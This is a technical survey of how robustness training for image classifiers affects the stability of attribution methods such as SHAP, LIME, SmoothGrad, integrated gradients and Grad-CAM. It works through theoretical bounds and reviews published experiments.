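With $L=5$ and $\|d\|=0.1$, no score can move by more than 1. This guarantee is weak if $f$ is a probability, because the scores then already lie between −1 and 1. Reducing $\|d\|$ to 0.01 gives a more useful limit of 0.1.

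The bound contains no second derivative. On the rippled line $f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$, where $L$ is 11, the SHAP score can change by at most 0.07 over the short distance in which the input gradient reverses. ReLU networks also have a finite $L$, although their gradients jump. The move from $(1,1.01)$ to $(1.01,1)$ that flipped the input gradient of $\min(x_1,x_2)$ leaves its SHAP scores at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. So a penalty that only shortens the gradient does not guarantee a stable gradient direction, but it helps SHAP if it shortens the gradient at the masked copies.

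Shrinking $f$ would shrink $L$ and the scores without making the ranking any steadier. SHAP is partly protected against this because its scores add up to the difference between the output on $x$ and the output on the fully hidden picture. With $N$ features, the map's length is at least the size of that difference divided by $\sqrt N$, so the SHAP maps can't become arbitrarily small while the network gives confident predictions for photographs but not for blank pictures.

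### Other ways of hiding features

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove bounds for three ways of filling in hidden features. For a single SHAP score, they come to:

| What replaces a hidden feature | Largest change in one score | Where $f$ must have Lipschitz constant $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed baseline value | $2L\lVert d\rVert$ | Copies with blank or grey patches |
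| Values from other data, whatever is visible (marginal) | $2L\lVert d\rVert$ | Mixtures of the input and other data |
| Values that fit the visible features (conditional) | $2(L+2BM)\lVert d\rVert$ | Realistic completions of the visible part |

Here $B$ is the largest output in absolute value, and $M$ limits how fast the distribution of values filled in for the hidden features shifts as the visible features change. Conditional filling needs the extra term $2BM$ because an attacker who alters the visible features also alters the values SHAP fills in. For two standardised Gaussian features with correlation $\rho$, Lin and colleagues' formula gives $M=\tfrac12\sqrt{2\rho/(1-\rho^2)}$. With $L=5$ and $B=1$, the constant $L+2BM$ is 5 for independent features, 8.1 at a correlation of 0.9 and 15 at 0.99.

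Conditional filling can help stability transfer to SHAP because it keeps the copies realistic, and a network that is smooth around real inputs is then more likely to be smooth where SHAP evaluates it. But the bound also depends on $M$, a property of the data that training the network cannot lower. Analysts mostly explain image classifiers with a fixed baseline, which makes the bound depend only on the network but produces unrealistic copies.

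Without the limit on how many patches may receive a score, LIME's scores are also weighted sums of outputs on masked copies. Lin and colleagues could not derive the weights' norm in closed form, but they computed it numerically and found that it matched SHAP's at LIME's default settings. They also found that for 10 to 25 features, default LIME is nearly identical to the Banzhaf value, which is similar to the Shapley value but weights all subsets equally. With the default setting for images, a half-hidden copy gets about 71% of the weight of the intact picture, and most random masks hide about half the patches. So although LIME gives the most weight to copies close to the original, its scores depend largely on half-hidden ones.

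These bounds also leave out some steps in LIME's software. For tabular data, LIME can first sort each feature into bins. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) points out that two almost identical inputs on either side of a bin's edge can then get completely different explanations, however smooth the model is. For images, the bounds assume that the attack does not change how LIME divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar pixels.

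### Masked copies lie outside the training region

A penalty on input gradients within the range of a typical 8/255 attack covers none of the partly hidden copies that image SHAP depends on. For a 224-by-224 colour image with values between 0 and 1, such an attack moves the image about 12 units. Hiding half the image moves it about 69 units, if a typical value differs from the grey filling by 0.25.

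Smoothness near the photograph could still help if it extended far enough. If the gradient is $K$-Lipschitz along the whole line from $x$ to a masked copy $z$, then

$$\|\nabla f(z)\|\le\|\nabla f(x)\|+K\|z-x\|$$

With $K=0.1$ and a distance of 69, the norm of the gradient at $z$ could be up to 6.9 larger than at $x$. Low curvature therefore limits $L$ at the masked copies if it extends all the way to them, but not if it extends only 12 units.

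Lin and colleagues also show that if two networks differ by at most $e$ on some region, and a share $q$ of the filled-in copies for a subset $S$ falls inside it, their values of $v(S)$ differ by at most $eq+2B(1-q)$. If the region is a small neighbourhood of the photographs and the filling is grey, $q is usually zero and the bound is $2B$, which holds for any two networks. So two networks can get the same penalty near the photographs while one has steady SHAP scores and the other erratic ones. A penalty on integrated gradients also covers inputs further from the photographs, but only dimmed versions of the whole picture.

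The colour used to fill hidden patches also determines which copies of the image LIME tests. *GLIME* (2023) compares image LIME with six fillings: black, white, red, blue, yellow and the average colour of the hidden patch. Even with more than 2,000 samples, the overlap between the top-scoring patches under different fillings stayed below 0.7. A network that is smooth on black-filled copies may not be smooth on white-filled ones, and an analyst may use either.

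Khan and colleagues try to relax the requirement that $f$ be smooth everywhere. They call a function probabilistically Lipschitz if, for random inputs $x$ and $x'$ from the data at most $r$ apart,

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\|x-x'\|\,\big]\ge1-\alpha$$

This is attractive because one can estimate $\alpha$ by drawing pairs of inputs. By their theorem for SHAP, the whole map then changes by at most $2\sqrt N L\|x-x'\|$ with probability at least $1-\beta$, for some $\beta\ge\alpha$. They assume that the data distribution includes both real and masked inputs, and state that $\beta$ approaches $\alpha$ as masked inputs become rare. However, $\alpha$ then also provides less information about masked inputs.

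The function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with the earlier spike at $(0,3)$ is a counterexample. If all real inputs lie close to $(1,3)$, the function has $L=1$ on every pair of them, so $\alpha=0$. But moving from $(1,3)$ to $(1,3.1)$ changes the SHAP map from $(0,1)$ to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, a distance of 0.71, which exceeds the theorem's bound of 0.28. Khan and colleagues state a similar theorem, without any assumption about masked inputs, for explainers that hide one feature at a time. That theorem fails for the same move, because the first feature's score jumps from 0 to 1. To guarantee stable SHAP scores, one has to measure the smoothness of $f$ on the masked copies.

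### Experiments with regularised networks

Lin and colleagues first checked their bounds on a logistic regression with four Gaussian features, where they could calculate $L$ exactly. They explained 50 test points before and after random changes of various sizes. The largest change in the SHAP map stayed below the bound. It grew in proportion when they multiplied the model's coefficients by factors from 0.05 to 2. The bounds were loose, especially for conditional filling, where the formula allows an infinite change if two features are perfectly correlated but the measured changes were modest.

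They then trained neural networks with different amounts of weight decay. More weight decay tends to lower $L$ because the product of the layers' weight norms limits $L$. The data were 4,898 white wines with 11 measurements each, the MNIST handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For the wines, they calculated SHAP exactly from all 2,048 subsets of the measurements. For the images, they hid square patches and estimated the scores from 10,000 or 20,000 random masks.

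On the wine and digit datasets, more weight decay made the SHAP maps change less, for every filling and every size of input change tested. LIME gave similar results. Pearson and Spearman correlations showed the same trend, so the gain did not come only from smaller scores. The SHAP trend also held on the larger photographs, although heavy weight decay could reduce accuracy on them.

This is good evidence that a network with smaller weights gives steadier SHAP scores under ordinary noise. It is weaker evidence about attacks, since all the input changes were random. It is also little evidence about stability training, because weight decay affects the network's output on every input, including the masked copies SHAP uses, while a penalty applied near the photographs may not affect the output on those copies. If stability training also keeps the weights small, SHAP scores should be steadier.

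Khan and colleagues constrained the weights more directly. After each training step, they scaled back any layer whose Lipschitz constant exceeded a limit. Networks with tighter limits gave steadier explanations under all three explainers they tested. For neural networks, though, their version of SHAP was a gradient-based approximation, so the experiment hardly tests outputs on masked copies. Their stability measure also depends on the absolute change in the map, which falls if a constrained network gives smaller scores. Measured stability was always above their predicted lower bound, but they set $r$ to the median distance between training points, so half of all pairs counted as neighbours. The comparison therefore concerns much larger differences between inputs than an attribution attack makes.

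### Where the two families meet

There is one case in which stability transfers exactly between a gradient-based explainer and a version of LIME. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, study C-LIME, a continuous variant for numerical features. It adds Gaussian noise to every feature, weights all the noisy copies equally, and fits a linear model to the outputs by least squares. If $a$ is a noisy copy with variance $\sigma^2$ in each feature, the fitted coefficient for feature $i$ is, on average over many copies,

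$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(a_i,f(a))}{\sigma^2}=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(a)\right]$$

C-LIME and exact SmoothGrad give the same map for the same Gaussian noise, by Stein's lemma, a property of Gaussian noise. So if training makes a network's exact SmoothGrad maps steadier, its C-LIME maps for that noise become equally steady. For $f(x)=x^3$ at $x=1$ with $\sigma=0.5$, both C-LIME and SmoothGrad give 3.75, while the input gradient is 3.

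Some of that stability again comes from the noise itself. Agarwal and colleagues state that if the gradient's norm is at most $G$, both explanations have Lipschitz constant $G/(2\sigma)$. That constant is slightly too small. For $f(x)=|x|$ and $\sigma=0.2$, moving from 0 to 0.05 changes the SmoothGrad score from 0 to about 0.20, but the stated bound on the change is only 0.125. Replacing the factor ½ with $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ corrects the constant, because the absolute difference between the densities of two Gaussians whose centres are $\|d\|$ apart integrates to at most $0.80\|d\|/\sigma$.

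The match is exact only with infinitely many copies. On business data with 10 to 15 features, Agarwal and colleagues found close agreement after about 100 copies, and SmoothGrad was the steadier of the two when both used the same number. The difference is much greater for photographs, where a least-squares fit to 150,000 separate pixel values needs more than 150,000 copies, while SmoothGrad works with 50.

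Image LIME avoids this by scoring superpixels, so the theorem does not cover it. Each superpixel is either shown or greyed out, so the noise is not Gaussian and Stein's lemma does not apply. The fit measures how much the model's output changes when a superpixel is shown rather than hidden. For $x^3$ at $x=1$ with a baseline of 0, that change is 1, not 3.75. Stable SmoothGrad maps therefore guarantee stable C-LIME maps, but not stable image LIME explanations.

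*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows more broadly that eight explainers, including LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and the input gradient, can all be seen as fitting a linear function to $f$, each with its own neighbourhood and measure of error. SmoothGrad matches gradients under Gaussian noise, and the input gradient is the limit as that noise vanishes. Integrated gradients matches gradients on scaled copies of the input, and LIME and SHAP match outputs under on/off masks. Grad-CAM does not fit this framework.

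A shared form does not by itself make stability transfer. Han and colleagues prove that any explanation that fits $f$ well in one neighbourhood fits badly in some other, unless $f$ is close to linear overall. Their theorem concerns accuracy, but near-linearity matters for stability too. Suppose a single linear function with weights $w$ stays within $e$ of $f$ on the masked copies of both $x$ and $x+d$. Each difference $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$ then lies within $2e$ of its linear value, so

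$$|\phi_i(x+d)-\phi_i(x)|\le|w_id_i|+4e$$

A smoother function could stabilise SHAP as well as the gradient in this way, but it would have to be very smooth. A function with curvature $K$ can differ from its linear approximation by $KR^2/2$ at a distance $R$. This difference can be about 33 times as large at 69 units as at 12, so a function that is nearly linear under attack may be far from linear on half-grey pictures.

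In one of Han and colleagues' experiments, a network predicted life expectancy from 20 national statistics. Its integrated-gradients explanations resembled those of LIME and SHAP, while the input gradient and SmoothGrad formed a separate group. This does not establish that training on integrated gradients would stabilise SHAP scores better than training on the input gradient, because the grouping partly reflects units. On a linear function with a zero baseline, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all give $w_ix_i$, while the gradient gives $w_i$. Explanations that are similar at one input may also change differently when the input changes.

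### Sampling noise

With 50 patches there are about $10^{15}$ possible masks, so LIME and SHAP usually work from a random sample of them. Two runs on the same image and network then give different scores. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, selecting the five most important features each time, and only three features appeared consistently. The feature selection method can add to the inconsistency by picking up spurious features. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that the inconsistency gets worse when analysts save time by making fewer queries to the model.

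Marginal and conditional filling add more randomness because they sample the hidden values. Lin and colleagues prove that, for outputs between −1 and 1, about 740 draws are enough to estimate a single $v(S)$ to within 0.1 with 95% probability. In their experiments, this sampling noise added a roughly fixed amount to the measured change in an explanation, however small the change in the input.

This can hide real transfer. If each of $N$ scores has noise of variance $\tau^2$, independent between runs, then

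$$\mathbb E\big[(\text{measured change})^2\big]=(\text{true change})^2+2N\tau^2$$

Suppose training halves the true change in a LIME map from 0.2 to 0.1, and noise alone typically changes the map by 0.3. The measured change then falls by only about 12%, from 0.36 to 0.32, and a researcher might conclude that hardly any stability had transferred.

Stability training does not affect which masks the explainer draws. It could reduce the effect of the draw by bringing the network's output closer to a sum of separate contributions from each patch, but the noise would disappear only if the output were exactly such a sum. A simpler solution is to test the original and altered images with the same masks, for instance by fixing the random seed, which removes the differences that come purely from the draw. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures those differences by running the explainer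 repeatedly with the image, classifier and patches fixed, and averaging the Spearman correlation over all pairs of runs. If that average is 0.6, a correlation of about 0.6 between explanations of the original and attacked images, computed with fresh masks, is no evidence that the attack had any effect.

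## Experiments on explainers built from input gradients

The theory does not settle whether a network trained for stable integrated gradients still has small, rapid fluctuations in its output that the input gradient would reveal. Testing this requires training on one explainer and attacking another. Most such experiments date from 2019 and 2020 and used convolutional image classifiers. Their results are easy to misread because some training losses named after an explainer penalise something else.

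### What the losses penalise

IG-NORM, the loss of Chen and colleagues, is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[\ell(x,y;\theta)+\lambda\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')\big\|_1\Big]$$

Here $\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')$ applies integrated gradients to the training loss $\ell$ instead of the class score, with the original image $x$ as the baseline. The path therefore runs from $x$ to its slightly altered copy $x'$ and does not pass near the black image that analysts usually use as the baseline.

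Write $d=x'-x$. Each feature adds $|d_i|$ times the absolute value of its average derivative along the path. If $d$ is so small that the gradient hardly changes on the way, that average is just the derivative at $x$, and the sum is largest when every $|d_i|$ equals $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_{\|d\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x+d)\big\|_1\approx\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|_1$$

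If the gradient of $\ell$ is $K$-Lipschitz, the error is at most $K\|d\|^2/2$, which vanishes faster than the penalty as the changes shrink. So for small changes, IG-NORM is a penalty on the size of the input gradient. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that their loss becomes a gradient penalty Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1992 if only the first term of the sum that approximates the integral is kept. That penalty contains nothing specific to integrated gradients, so there is little reason to expect its benefits to be limited to that explainer.

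For larger changes, the approximation can fail badly. If the loss is the rippled line $x+0.01\sin(1000x)$, then at $x=0$ with $\varepsilon=8/255$ the gradient penalty is about 0.35, but the IG-NORM penalty is about 0.04 because the ripples cancel along the path. A loss trained with IG-NORM can therefore still have fine ripples, and even a small gradient need not be stable.

The loss is also closely related to adversarial training, which trains a network to predict correctly under the small input changes that raise its loss most. The entries of $\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')$ add up to $\ell(x')-\ell(x)$ by completeness, and their 1-norm is at least as large as that sum. IG-NORM is therefore an upper bound on the loss that adversarial training minimises when $\lambda=1$. Chen and colleagues show that replacing the 1-norm with a sum gives adversarial training exactly.

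*Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian, 2020) treats $\mathrm{IG}(x,x')$ as the difference between the ordinary integrated-gradients maps for $x'$ and $x$, both computed from a black baseline. This difference generally equals $\mathrm{IG}(x,x')$ only when both are summed over all features. For $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, moving from $(1,1)$ to $(1,1.1)$ changes the ordinary map from $(0.5,0.5)$ to $(0.55,0.55)$, a difference of $(0.05,0.05)$. Integrated gradients along the short path between the two points gives $(0,0.1)$. Both sum to 0.1, but they differ by feature, so penalising one is not equivalent to penalising the other.

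Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, do penalise the change in the ordinary map. Their loss, AAT, adds

$$\lambda\max_{\|\tilde x-x\|_\infty<\varepsilon}\tfrac12\Big(1-\rho\big(\mathrm{IG}(\tilde x),\mathrm{IG}(x)\big)\Big)$$

where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation between the two maps, each computed from a black baseline. This is the closest of these losses to what "training on integrated gradients" suggests.

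Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR), from Wang and colleagues, adds $\beta s\,\xi_{\max}$ to the classification loss, where $\xi_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of their approximate Hessian at the training image, $\beta$ is 0.3 in the main experiments, and $s$ is a scale factor. It uses no attribution map and needs no search for a damaging input change. The Hessian at a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 rows, but with ten classes the eigenvalue can be computed from a 10-by-10 matrix. An epoch of training took 0.18 hours with SSR and 0.44 hours with IG-NORM.

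SSR and IG-NORM affect the network in similar ways. For two classes, SSR's eigenvalue, given earlier, is $p(1-p)\|w_1-w_2\|^2$ and the squared length of the loss gradient is $(1-p)^2\|w_1-w_2\|^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the class-score gradients. Both methods therefore push the network towards class scores with similar gradients, and this pressure weakens as the network becomes confident. IG-NORM's search for damaging changes partly offsets the weakening by looking for nearby inputs where the loss is steep.

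Attributional Robustness Training (ART), from Singh and colleagues, makes the gradient of the correct class's score resemble the image. Let $g^y$ be that gradient, $g^{j}$ the gradient of the highest-scoring wrong class, and $D$ the cosine distance. The added loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{attr}}=\log\Big(1+\exp\big(D(g^{y},x)-D(g^{j},x)\big)\Big)$$

For each training image, ART takes three steps towards a nearby copy that makes this loss large, then trains on the copy. The argument for it is a triangle inequality. Two gradients that are each close to their own image must be close to each other if the images are:

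$$\max_\delta\|g^y(x+\delta)-g^y(x)\|\le2\max_\delta\|g^y(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\|+\varepsilon$$

The network here is trained for stable input gradients, so integrated gradients is a held-out method, even though Singh and colleagues use it for their main results.

### From integrated gradients to other explainers

Chen and colleagues and Sarkar and colleagues both used integrated gradients to train their networks, and tested them only with that explainer. Sarkar and colleagues add two penalties. One concentrates the correct class's map on few pixels, and the other weights changes in the map by how much each pixel mattered originally. On images of 17 kinds of flowers, their top-1,000 intersection was 69.5%, compared with 66.3% for a variant of IG-NORM. These results compare the methods on the explainer used in training, but don't test whether the stability transfers to other explainers.

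Wang and colleagues attacked each explainer directly on CIFAR-10 networks with four kinds of training. The attack pushes down the 20 highest-scoring features. Their score is the area under a curve of cosine distance against attack size, from 2/255 to 16/255 on a logarithmic axis of width 3, so dividing a score by 3 gives an average cosine distance. Percentages show the fall from ordinary training:

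| Training (training accuracy) | Integrated gradients | Input gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| IG-NORM (49.5%) | 0.06 (90%) | 0.12 (83%) | 0.12 (81%) |
| SSR (81.2%) | 0.35 (42%) | 0.45 (36%) | 0.35 (44%) |
| Adversarial (82.9%) | 0.36 (40%) | 0.55 (21%) | 0.47 (24%) |

IG-NORM stabilised the two held-out explainers almost as much as it stabilised integrated gradients. The falls were even larger, at 97%, 96% and 88%, under a different attack that pushes the map towards a chosen picture. If the training had stabilised only integrated gradients, direct attacks on the input gradient should have worked as well as before. SmoothGrad's own smoothing does not fully explain its result, because on the ordinary network smoothing lowered the score only from 0.70 to 0.62.

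These large falls call for caution because the IG-NORM network fits only half its training images, and a network that has learned little may have a simple, smooth function for that reason alone. Wang and colleagues also found IG-NORM sensitive to its starting weights and reported the best of several attempts. Poor fit does not seem to bring stability automatically, since raising $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.9 in SSR cut training accuracy from 81% to 62% without reliably improving every stability measure. Still, a CIFAR-10 network with 49.5% accuracy is of little use to an analyst.

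The three explainers were also more alike than their names imply. Wang and colleagues multiplied the input-gradient and SmoothGrad maps by the image before comparing them, and integrated gradients with a black baseline already includes that multiplication. A bright pixel can therefore keep a high score under all three, even if its derivative changes somewhat. The same factor is present in the ordinary network's maps, so it doesn't explain the gains, but the experiment is weaker evidence about the plain gradient than it appears from the table.

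Wang and Kong's comparison, described earlier, partly addresses both concerns. It was run by different researchers, who measured transfer by rank instead of angle and also found it nearly complete from IG-NORM to the input gradient.

### How strong the evidence from SSR is

SSR reached 81.2% training accuracy and still lowered all three scores by 36 to 44%. SmoothGrad's gain in stability matters most here because SmoothGrad samples well outside the attack region. For a CIFAR-10 image, noise of 0.1 moves a typical noisy copy about 5.5 units, while an attack of 8/255 moves the image at most 1.7. SSR penalises only the training image itself, so any smoothing that steadied SmoothGrad must have extended beyond that image.

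These gains are too small to settle the matter because the adversarial baseline in the same table was close to ordinary training. Wang and colleagues kept pixel values between 0 and 255 and limited adversarial changes to a Euclidean length of 0.25. Changing a single pixel value by a quarter of a brightness level would reach that limit, while shifting every value by 8 levels gives a length of about 443. They note that adversarial training worked much better with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Even so, the nearly ordinary training used for the baseline lowered the scores by 21 to 40%.

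Some of that fall may be chance variation between networks. Ivankay and colleagues trained ordinary digit classifiers from seven kinds of random starting weights. All were about 99% accurate, but the top-50 intersection for the input gradient under attack ranged from 0.09 to 0.27. Wang and colleagues trained 11 SSR networks to check how much their results varied, but compared them with single scores for the other kinds of training. SSR probably improved stability, since it lowered the cosine scores for all three explainers under both attacks, but we can't tell from the table how much of the 36 to 44% fall it caused.

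Large-scale adversarial training gives clearer evidence. Wang and colleagues also attacked a large ImageNet network that had been adversarially trained with changes of up to 8/255 to every input value. Its cosine scores were 0.18 for integrated gradients, 0.31 for the input gradient and 0.22 for SmoothGrad, compared with 0.76, 0.93 and 0.49 for an ordinary network. The training rewarded only stable predictions, so none of the three explainers was a training target. A common cause in the learned function explains these results more naturally than three separate effects on the explainers.

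The choice of measure can still reverse a result. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, adversarial training improved the input gradient's cosine score from 0.70 to 0.55 (lower is better) but worsened its top-20 score from 0.51 to 0.43 (higher is better). The overall direction of the map changed less, but which features scored highest changed more.

### A loss that does penalise the integrated-gradients map

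AAT is a better test of whether stability under ordinary integrated gradients spreads to the input gradient. Ivankay and colleagues attacked the input gradient, without multiplying it by the image, on MNIST networks trained from the same seven kinds of starting weights. AAT improved both measures every time, raising the average top-50 intersection from 0.18 to 0.36 and the average Kendall correlation from 0.13 to 0.25. Adversarial training averaged 0.25 for intersection and 0.17 for correlation, with some correlations close to zero.

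The gains were much larger for integrated gradients, the explainer used in training. In the paper's main comparison on MNIST, AAT raised its top-50 intersection from 0.43 to 0.76 and its Kendall correlation from 0.10 to 0.72. If the networks in the experiment on starting weights used AAT as the paper defines it, the input gradient's top-50 intersection rose a little over half as much, and its Kendall correlation about a fifth as much.

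The theory allows such a gap, but MNIST makes it larger. Most pixels in its images are black, and integrated gradients from a black baseline gives a black pixel a score of exactly zero. An attack can brighten the pixel, but the score stays small while the pixel is dark. The input gradient of a black pixel need not be zero, so its ranking of background pixels can change freely. Repeating the experiment on colour photographs would show how much of the gap comes from the network.

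AAT networks also remained vulnerable to attacks on their predictions, which reduced accuracy to 0.0% on MNIST and 0.02% on a reduced version of ImageNet, where the top-300 intersection for integrated gradients was 0.91. These failed predictions are not evidence of hidden curvature, because a function can be steep without being curved. With very large weights, the linear function $w\cdot x$ changes greatly after a tiny step, but its gradient is constant. The Pearson correlation also ignores scale, so AAT would allow an attack to halve every score in the map, which would also halve the difference in output between the image and the black picture. Steepness does, however, weaken the guarantees for LIME and SHAP.

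### From the input gradient to integrated gradients

Singh and colleagues tested ART by attacking integrated gradients directly on 1,000 test images per dataset, with changes of up to 8/255. Each cell gives the top-$k$ intersection and then the Kendall correlation, both multiplied by 100:

| Dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 40.25 / 49.17 | 69.00 / 72.27 | 92.90 / 91.76 |
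| SVHN (house numbers) | 60.43 / 56.50 | 39.67 / 55.56 | 61.37 / 72.60 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 68.74 / 76.48 | 86.13 / 88.42 | 91.96 / 89.34 |
| Flower (17 kinds) | 38.22 / 56.43 | 80.84 / 84.14 | 79.84 / 84.87 |

On CIFAR-10, training with a loss written for the input gradient more than doubled the top-100 intersection for integrated gradients, a gain of about 53 points. The input gradient's own intersection rose by about 62 points, from 13.72 to 76.07. The same network also had steadier GradSHAP maps, with an intersection of 48.31 instead of 4.5. Because GradSHAP uses gradients, this result does not show how the training affects SHAP calculated from outputs on masked images.

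The SVHN result suggests that findings from CIFAR-10 may not generalise. On SVHN, ART raised the Kendall correlation by 16 points but the top-100 intersection by less than one. The ranking over the whole image became more stable, but the set of top-ranked pixels, which an analyst would look at first, was hardly more stable. Adversarial training made that set less stable, lowering the intersection by 21 points.

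Adversarial training also does much of what the stability losses do. It matched ART on flowers and achieved three quarters of ART's gain in top-100 intersection on traffic signs. In Chen and colleagues' own results on flowers, top-1,000 intersection was 8.12% with ordinary training, 55.87% with adversarial training and 64.68% with IG-NORM. Adversarial training, which has no explanation term, therefore achieved 84% of IG-NORM's gain, though its share was only 35% on images of clothing. ART calculates its classification loss on perturbed images, so its gains combine the effect of image resemblance with that of training on perturbed images.

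### Is the gradient stable only because the image is?

ART's gradients may be stable because they copy the image, which an attacker can barely change. For a CIFAR-10 image with a typical pixel value of 0.5, an attack of 8/255 rotates the image vector by less than 4 degrees. If the gradient were exactly proportional to the image along the whole path from black, integrated gradients would score each pixel value by its square and so rank the values by brightness. The attack could then change the order only of values less than 16/255 apart.

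Such stability would still be a real property of the function. Since $f$ alone determines the input gradient, training can make the gradient resemble the image throughout a neighbourhood only by changing $f$ there. The function $\tfrac12\|x\|^2$, for instance, has the image itself as its gradient and a curvature of 1 everywhere. The explanation would be less useful, however, because a map that mostly reproduces the photograph shows where the picture is bright, and an analyst could mistake its clarity for evidence about what the model relies on.

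The bound behind ART is also informative only when the cosine similarity between the gradient and the image is above 0.5. If the similarity is 0.5 or lower, the gradient and the image, each scaled to length 1, are at least 1 apart. The bound on the change in the gradient is then at least 2, which is already the largest possible distance between two vectors of length 1.

Singh and colleagues ran a comparison that helps separate the effect of resemblance. On CIFAR-10 they replaced ART's loss with the largest change in the gradient itself, which contains no reference to the image's appearance:

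| Loss added in training | Top-100 intersection | Kendall correlation | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.25 | 49.17 | 95.26% |
| Change in the gradient | 74.78 | 71.40 | 91.34% |
| Euclidean distance from gradient to image | 68.41 | 69.75 | 91.66% |
| Cosine distance from gradient to image | 91.25 | 89.28 | 89.21% |
| ART | 92.90 | 91.76 | 89.84% |

All the stability figures are for integrated gradients. Penalising only the change in the input gradient gave about two thirds of ART's gain in top-100 intersection and half its gain in Kendall correlation. So stability transfers from the input gradient to integrated gradients even when no loss term trains the gradient to resemble the image. The remaining gain may come from that resemblance.

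This comparison is among the best evidence of transfer, because nearly all of the path from black to the image lies outside the region covered by the training penalty. A half-brightness copy of a CIFAR-10 image is about 14 units from the original, but the penalty covers a distance of at most 1.7. Either the smoothing extended to much dimmer copies, or gradients close to the original image largely determine the integrated-gradients map. Measuring the gradient's stability at several brightness levels would distinguish the two explanations.

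If image resemblance matters, ART should work less well when the image is a poor guide to the object. Ivankay and colleagues found this on MNIST, where ART's top-50 intersection was 0.52, compared with 0.43 for ordinary training and 0.76 for AAT. They point out that a black pixel adds nothing to the product of image and gradient, so the resemblance term sets no specific target for the gradient there. Rescaling the images so that black became −1 raised the intersection only to 0.58, and it introduced an arbitrary target by making the loss favour negative gradients on the background. Sarkar and colleagues expect similar problems with dark objects and with bright pixels outside the object, because resemblance would shift the scores away from what the network should recognise.

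### How much the test itself matters

Comparisons between papers can mislead even when they use the same dataset and measure. Singh and colleagues list IG-NORM's 64.68% on the flower dataset beside ART's 79.84%, but they took the IG-NORM figure from Chen and colleagues, who used a smaller network. Ordinary training gave 8.12% on that network and 38.22% on the larger one, so IG-NORM gained 57 points over ordinary training and ART gained 42. The change of architecture alone added 30 points, which is more than the reported advantage of many stability methods over their rivals.

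The choice of attack matters at least as much. Under the attack that disrupts the highest-scoring pixels, the top-100 intersection for integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 was 69.00 for the adversarially trained network and 92.90 for the ART network. Singh and colleagues then tried a targeted attack, which pushes an image's attribution map towards that of another image. The scores fell to 31.81 and 70.64, so both networks were less stable than the standard test suggested, and the gap between them was wider. The researchers also checked that ART's accuracy held up under stronger attacks and one that needs no gradients, but those attacks were aimed at the predictions, not the explanations.

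Attacks on ReLU networks have another weakness, because changing a gradient requires second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in such a network. Attackers therefore replace ReLU with softplus, and Ivankay and colleagues found that the measured stability of a single ordinary network changed considerably with the softplus parameter $\beta$. At extreme values the second derivatives vanished and the attack found nothing useful. A training method that alters how well a given $\beta$ works would therefore appear to improve stability without doing so, for both the trained explainer and the held-out ones. Repeating each direct attack with several values of $\beta$ and keeping the most damaging result would largely remove this doubt.

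## Experiments on Grad-CAM and attention maps

The maps from the input gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients depend only on $f$, so making $f$ smoother stabilises all three if the smoothness extends far enough. Grad-CAM and attention maps also depend on how the network computes $f$, which most stability losses don't constrain. In experiments, when the input gradient becomes more stable, Grad-CAM often but not reliably does too, while attention maps often become less stable.

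### Why a smooth function need not steady Grad-CAM

ResNets and many other image classifiers average each of their last feature maps $A^k$ and pass the averages to a linear layer. Grad-CAM's channel weights are then constants, so only the feature maps can change the explanation $L$. If each map has $Z$ cells and the linear layer gives map $k$ a weight of $w^c_k$ in the score $f_c$ of class $c$, the channel weights are $w^c_k/Z$. Since ReLU never enlarges a difference,

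$$\|L(x+d)-L(x)\|\le\frac1Z\sum_k|w^c_k|\,\|A^k(x+d)-A^k(x)\|$$

Grad-CAM is stable if the feature maps change slowly. The curvature of $f$ does not appear in the bound.

Training on the input gradient affects the feature maps only indirectly. The gradient of $f_c$ is a weighted sum of the gradients of all the cells, and changes in different cells can cancel. Suppose a network has one input feature and one feature map with two cells:

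$$A_1=1+x+\sin(1000x),\qquad A_2=1+x-\sin(1000x)$$

If the map's weight is 1, the class score is the average of the cells, $1+x$, which has a constant input gradient and no curvature. But the Grad-CAM map flips from about $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ as $x$ goes from $0.0016$ to $0.0047$. No penalty computed from $f$ alone could measure this change, so transfer to Grad-CAM depends on whether training also happens to stabilise the feature maps.

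### Grad-CAM under seven kinds of training

Mehrpanah and colleagues trained a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They attacked six gradient-based explainers directly, including Grad-CAM, using 500 images per network. They compared ordinary training with six alternatives:

- a penalty on the squared length of the input gradient of the correct class's log-probability
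- a high learning rate
- adversarial training
- sharpness-aware minimisation, which keeps the loss low even after small changes to the network's weights
- a smooth activation function in place of ReLU from the start of training
- the same replacement after training

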